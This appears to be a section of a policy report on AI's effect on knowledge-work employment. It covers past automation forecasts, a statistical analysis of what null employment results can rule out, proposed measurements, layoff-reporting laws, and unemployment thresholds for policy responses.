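Frey and Osborne did fairly well on routine clerical work. They gave bank tellers a 98% probability of automation, and the number of tellers has since fallen a lot. They did badly on creative work, which they expected to be hard to automate, giving software developers and writers about 4% each. Language models turned out to be unusually good at writing both code and prose. A 2016 OECD study by Melanie Arntz and colleagues put only 9% of US jobs at high risk, largely because it accounted for people in the same occupation doing different tasks.

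Total US employment grew from about 144 million in 2013 to 163.5 million in 2025. That doesn't refute Frey and Osborne's 47% figure, since they said they were not estimating how many jobs would actually be automated. But it does show that the many people who read their forecast of what machines could do as a forecast about employment were wrong. Geoffrey Hinton made the same mistake about radiologists.

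People have usually adopted new technology later than its inventors expected. Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab at Yale points out in the *New York Times* article that many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have gone digital. The median economist expects workers to use AI for 10.1% of their working hours in 2030. The share was 6.3% in mid-2026, and if it kept growing at its recent rate it would reach about 11% by the beginning of 2030. The forecast therefore includes no acceleration, which seems too cautious if AI keeps improving at its present speed.

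Forecasts of mass unemployment have the worst record. In 1978, the BBC program *Horizon* said that microprocessors would eliminate millions of jobs in offices, shops and factories, and Chicago Booth Review notes that the program's description would fit AI today with very few changes. This record is a good reason to start from Berger's view. But it comes from machines that could do only some of people's work, so it would be a much poorer guide if the AI Futures Project is right.

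## What the data cannot yet rule out, and which measurements would decide

Forecasts can differ so widely partly because employment records don't settle which is right. Most studies that cover workers of all ages find no clear loss of jobs in occupations exposed to AI. That result could mean that AI has eliminated no jobs, or that the data are too imprecise to show the losses.

### How large a loss the null results allow

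In their November 2026 paper on null results, Meng and Chen imagine an extreme case they call full conversion, in which employers turn every hour that AI saves into lost employment. They then check whether the data could tell this case from one with no loss at all. Their main example reworks the Budget Lab at Yale's comparison of more and less exposed occupations, using the monthly household survey from early 2022 to early 2026. The calculation has four steps:

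1. Workers report saving about 0.36 of an hour for every hour they use AI.
2. If AI hours rise in proportion to observed exposure, people in the more exposed occupations spend about 13 percentage points more of their working time using AI than people in the less exposed ones.
3. Full conversion would then cut employment in the more exposed occupations by 0.36 × 13%, or about 4.6%, relative to the others.
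4. In the survey, employment in the more exposed occupations grew 1.3% more than in the others, with a confidence interval from −5.0% to +7.6%. A loss of 4.6% is inside that interval.

The 13 points and the 4.6% follow from the paper's figures, but Meng and Chen state the comparison per unit of AI time. If employers had turned all of the saved time into job cuts, the response would be 0.36. The data can't exclude this because they allow a response of up to 0.39. Reworking a similar comparison by Chandar gives a limit of 0.45, against 0.35 for full conversion. The survey would look much the same whether employers had turned all of the saved time into job cuts or none of it.

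The survey does rule out anything close to mass displacement by early 2026. A loss of half the jobs in the more exposed occupations would be ten times the largest fall in the survey's interval.

These limits depend on Meng and Chen's assumptions that every occupation responds the same way to an hour of AI use, and that the surveys of AI hours and of employment cover the same kinds of worker. They also assume that nothing else made exposed occupations grow faster or slower, and that displaced workers do not move into less exposed jobs, since such moves would exaggerate the gap.

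The most doubtful assumption is that AI hours rise in proportion to exposure. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, the hours workers report rise only about a quarter as steeply. Group averages can't show whether the same is true of individual occupations. If it is, full conversion would cut employment in the more exposed occupations by only about 1%, which is too little for a survey with a margin of error of about six points either way to detect.

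Meng and Chen also acknowledge that they made several choices after seeing the results, including which occupations to count. One earlier test, which allowed for the trend of 2015–19, had excluded full conversion. When they raised the number of simulated samples from 499 to almost two million, the limit came out at 0.38, just above the benchmark of 0.36, and the test no longer excluded it. Whether the limit falls just above or just below the benchmark matters little, because the loss they are looking for is about as small as the smallest loss the survey could detect.

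Occupations grow and shrink for many reasons, which makes the survey estimate imprecise. For 2015–19, before chatbots, the same method gives an interval almost as wide. In a separate test on 686 occupations in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey, the margin of error would have to shrink by 51% to 64% before the data could exclude full conversion of saved time into job cuts. Wider use of AI may help sooner than better surveys. If the gap in AI hours grew by half, full conversion would mean a job loss of about 7%, well outside the present interval. Another null result would then be real evidence that employers were not turning saved time into job cuts.

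Unemployment figures are even less sensitive. Meng and Chen calculate that if AI had been removing jobs at a steady rate since ChatGPT came out, the unemployment count in an average month would include only about 28 extra people for every 1,000 jobs lost up to then. This is because many people who lose a job never become unemployed, and 45% of the unemployed find work or stop looking each month.

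Meng and Chen do not apply their calculation to the 19% gap among young workers in the payroll study because they can't match its occupations to theirs. As a rougher comparison, the missing young workers amount to about 0.9% of jobs at the firms in that study, while American workers report that AI saves 2.2% of all work hours. The saved hours could therefore account for the whole gap if employers responded mainly by hiring fewer young people. AI is thus a plausible cause, though not the only plausible one.

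### What to measure for each condition

Of the six conditions for mass joblessness among knowledge workers, some are much harder to measure than others.

**Ability.** The most useful measurement would be the share of ordinary assignments that a client or manager accepts without changes, along with the cost of the AI and of checking its work. METR, Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety each measure part of this. None of them draws assignments at random from ordinary offices, so nobody knows how well their results apply to a typical clerk's work. If checking takes as long in 2028 as it does now, employers will still need most of the people who do the checking.

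**Adoption.** Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly survey measures the hours people spend using AI, but publishes them only for broad groups of occupations. Lawyers and paralegals are in the same group, although AI could affect them very differently. Meng and Chen want the people who track employment to publish AI hours by occupation alongside their comparisons. The survey also misses agents that work alone, such as one that reconciles accounts overnight, because no worker spends time using them.

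**Replacement.** To find out how much work AI does without a worker, researchers need to know whether anyone reads its output. Anthropic's records show who asked for a piece of work and how much direction they gave, but not what happened to it afterwards. The records would be much more useful if researchers could match them with the customers' staffing. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, made a similar suggestion at a Senate hearing, that the government link firms' answers about AI to their hiring and wages, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Much of the necessary data already exists, because the Census Bureau surveys firms' AI use and holds employer records of jobs and hires.

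**Demand.** The Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks the prices of services such as accounting and legal work, and the Census Bureau surveys service firms' revenue. Dividing revenue by price gives a rough measure of volume. Suppose AI halves the labor needed for a routine contract, the price falls by 30% and law firms' revenue from contracts falls by 10%. The firms would then sell about 29% more contracts but need about 36% fewer people. Much office work has no price, however, because companies do it for themselves, and outsiders don't know how many reports a company's finance department writes or what each one costs.

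**New tasks.** The best history of new work comes from the job titles that the Census Bureau adds to its lists each decade, but those updates are far too slow to settle this question. Job ads would show new titles within months, but an employer can put "AI" in front of an old title, and new work often appears inside existing jobs, as supervising agents did at Anthropic. A better measure would count the people hired for work that did not exist five years earlier and record what they did before. Palagashvili also asked for timely figures on people starting businesses on their own, who would not appear in job ads.

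Existing data don't show clearly whether people who lose jobs to AI find other work. Every two years, the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys people who have lost long-held jobs, asking whether they have found work and what it pays. The survey does not identify jobs lost to AI, covers too few people for economists to learn much about any one occupation, and leaves out graduates who never got a first job. State wage records cover far more people and show when they change employers, but generally don't give their occupations. Palagashvili wants employers to add occupations to the records, which would let economists see whether a dismissed claims clerk became an underwriter or a care worker, or found no new job.

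Two other measures would show the combined effect of these conditions. One is hiring and departures by age, since employers usually stop hiring before they dismiss people. ADP's payroll records include occupations but cover only its clients, while the Census records cover nearly all employers but classify jobs by industry rather than occupation. The other is the labor share, which economists can calculate without deciding which occupations AI affects, though a period of high profits unrelated to AI could also lower it.

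### Results that would count for or against

The table lists results that would distinguish mass displacement from a milder change, and from a recession with no AI effect. The figures for AI use, automation and the labor share come from scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, so they are guides rather than exact limits.

| What to measure | Counts against mass displacement | Counts for it | A recession alone |
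|---|---|---|---|
| Share of knowledge work done with AI | About 20% or less in 2030 | Near 50% in 2030 and rising | Little change |
| Share of that work with no person involved | About half | 90% or more | Little change |
| Services that AI makes cheaper | Sales grow enough to keep staff busy | Prices fall but sales barely grow | Sales fall, including for work AI can't do |
| New kinds of office work | People hold these jobs for years | Few appear, or AI soon does them | Fewer appear for a while |
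| Young workers in exposed jobs | Numbers recover when hiring does | Numbers keep falling, and older workers follow | Numbers fall, then recover |
| Displaced office workers | New jobs within months, at modestly lower pay | Searches of over a year, or far lower pay | Long searches that shorten in the recovery |
| Labor share of income | Near 60% | Below 56% and falling | Often rises at first, as profits fall faster than pay |
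| Output and office employment | Both grow | Output grows while employment falls | Both fall |

The share of knowledge work done with AI is the best single figure for ruling out mass displacement. If AI did or helped with only 20% of that work, knowledge employment in the model would fall by about 8% in the long run, even with the extreme scenario's other assumptions. A high share would not prove mass displacement, because employment would also depend on whether people were still involved in the work and how much new work appeared.

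The model's scenarios differ mostly after 2027, so reassuring figures for 2027 would be consistent with all of them. The results for 2028 and 2029 will be far more informative. A fast rise in unattended AI work could still show up before any job losses.

Output is the best way to tell whether AI or a recession is causing job losses. In a recession, people buy less, so companies produce less and need fewer workers. If AI is replacing workers, companies produce as much as before or more with fewer people. An insurer that settles 10% more claims with 30% fewer clerks did not cut those jobs because demand fell.

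Losses among young workers are a poor guide, because the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 produced similar ones in the same industries.

A recession and displacement by AI could easily come together, since companies have tended to make automation layoffs during downturns. Employment would then fall at firms with and without AI, and national figures could not separate the causes. To separate them, economists could check whether firms that relied heavily on agents before the downturn cut more office jobs than similar firms that did not. They could also wait for the recovery. If sales return to their old level but the office jobs do not, lower demand can no longer explain the loss. The second comparison is more convincing, but it comes too late to help people who lost their jobs early.

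### Who holds the data

Companies own much of the most useful data. ADP's records are precise enough to show within weeks what is happening to 23-year-old programmers, but ADP decides who may use them, so other economists can't easily repeat the analysis. Meng and Chen used only public data and published their code, so others can check their work, but the public surveys were too imprecise to settle their question.

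AI companies could fill the largest gap because they can see which tasks people hand over, and how often. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic proposed that governments require AI developers, including itself, and the firms that use AI to report how they use it and what happens to their workforces. It acknowledged that data from a single company is incomplete. An AI company also chooses what to publish and has a commercial interest in making its product look useful, which is a good argument for compulsory reports with common definitions.

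Without common definitions, more data may only add to the confusion. Survey estimates of how many firms and workers use AI already differ widely. Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked senators at the same hearing to set standards for such terms. Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper have a bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, that would add questions about AI to federal surveys and have the Labor Department track how workers move between affected jobs. Traders Union's *House committee advances bill to expand AI workforce data collection* reports progress on another bill, the AWARE Act, which would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics compile figures on AI adoption.

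### Rules on reporting layoffs

Several states now require employers to mention AI when they announce a mass layoff. The rules build on laws that make large employers warn workers and the state in advance.

| Rule | What employers must report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | Whether automation contributed, and which technology | In force since March 2025 |
| Connecticut layoff notices | Whether the layoffs relate to AI or other technology | In force since October 2026 |
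| California SB 951 | Which job functions AI or other automation will take over | Signed September 2026; takes effect July 2027 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Jobs and hours lost or created because of AI, and vacancies left unfilled | Passed by the legislature; unsigned in late August 2026 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs, to the US Labor Department | Bill in Congress |
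| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Whether AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff | Bill in Congress |

New York's experience so far is discouraging, since no company ticked the automation box in the first year. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella (2026) in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, thinks the box will be of little use until employers have clear guidance on what counts and whether they must answer.

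California's rule should produce better information, because it applies when automation is a substantial cause and requires employers to describe the work that software will take over. According to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), the state will publish a summary every quarter and must report to lawmakers by January 2028 on AI's effect on hiring. But the existing penalty for failing to give proper notice is at most $500 a day, or about $180,000 a year, which is not much for a large company. Outsiders would also struggle to prove that AI was a substantial cause.

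Notices of mass layoffs also miss the jobs that companies leave unfilled. Earlier drafts of the California bill would have made employers notify the state when AI led them to stop hiring, but lawmakers dropped that requirement before passing the bill.

New York's AI Labor Information Act would fill this gap by requiring publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how many positions they did not refill because of AI, as well as the jobs AI created. The Labor Department would publish the results by industry, region and size of business, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) describes one state senator's objection that nobody can tell which staffing changes AI caused.

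A strong objection to asking employers why jobs disappeared is that they may not know. When a clerk leaves and the manager doesn't replace her, sales may be weak, the budget may be tight and the new software may be good, and the manager may not know which mattered most. The manager could easily report how many claims the software settled without a person, how many clerks the company employed in January and December, and how many it hired. Economists could then compare companies to estimate how much the software contributed. A commentator quoted in a National Law Review article suggested that New York should also get usage data from AI companies instead of relying mainly on employers' own reports.

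GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills introduced in Congress between March 2025 and March 2026 that aim to assess or address AI's effects on workers. The Clarity Act has sponsors from both parties. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* describes a later draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would also affect how employers manage layoffs. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse.

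### Thresholds fixed in advance

People tend to read new figures in light of what they already believe, so it helps to decide beforehand which numbers should lead to action. Anthropic tried to do this in its June 2026 framework, which uses the US unemployment rate as the main trigger.

| Unemployment | What Anthropic proposes |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Savings accounts that give people a stake in economic growth, training grants, and insurance for workers who must take lower-paid jobs |
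| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for people who have used them up, and rules or incentives to slow displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, paid for with new taxes |

The framework doesn't put a number on the highest level. The figure of 25% comes from press coverage such as Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?*, which assumed that Anthropic meant the 1933 peak, during the Great Depression. The highest rate since the Second World War was nearly 15%, in April 2020. Because the threshold could be 15% or 25%, people could disagree about whether unemployment had reached it when unemployment was already very high.

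The unemployment rate is easy to understand and comes out every month, but it could stay below 25% even if most knowledge workers were out of work. Suppose 51 million of them lost their jobs and half stopped looking for work. The official rate would be about 22%, because it leaves out people who are not looking. Anthropic recommends also watching labor force participation, underemployment, wages and the labor share, but sets no thresholds for them. Tracking declines in labor force participation that aging does not explain would also help, because several economists expect displaced workers to leave the labor force.

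In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, overall unemployment reaches 11.9% in 2030, which is above the 10% threshold but below the highest one. AI could have been doing a large share of office work for a year or more before unemployment reached 10%, so a threshold based on unattended AI work would give governments more time to respond.

Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats proposed a different threshold in October 2026. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). This kind of trigger does not require proof that AI caused the unemployment, and laid-off workers need the money whatever the cause.

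The cause of job losses matters for what the government does next. In its framework, Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock, after which support can end, from a lasting fall in the demand for human work, which would need permanent changes. It warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make a lasting fall worse, because they tie people's income more closely to having a job. The unemployment rate would be the same in both cases at first, so governments would have to check whether output was growing, whether AI was doing the work unattended, and whether displaced people were finding new jobs.
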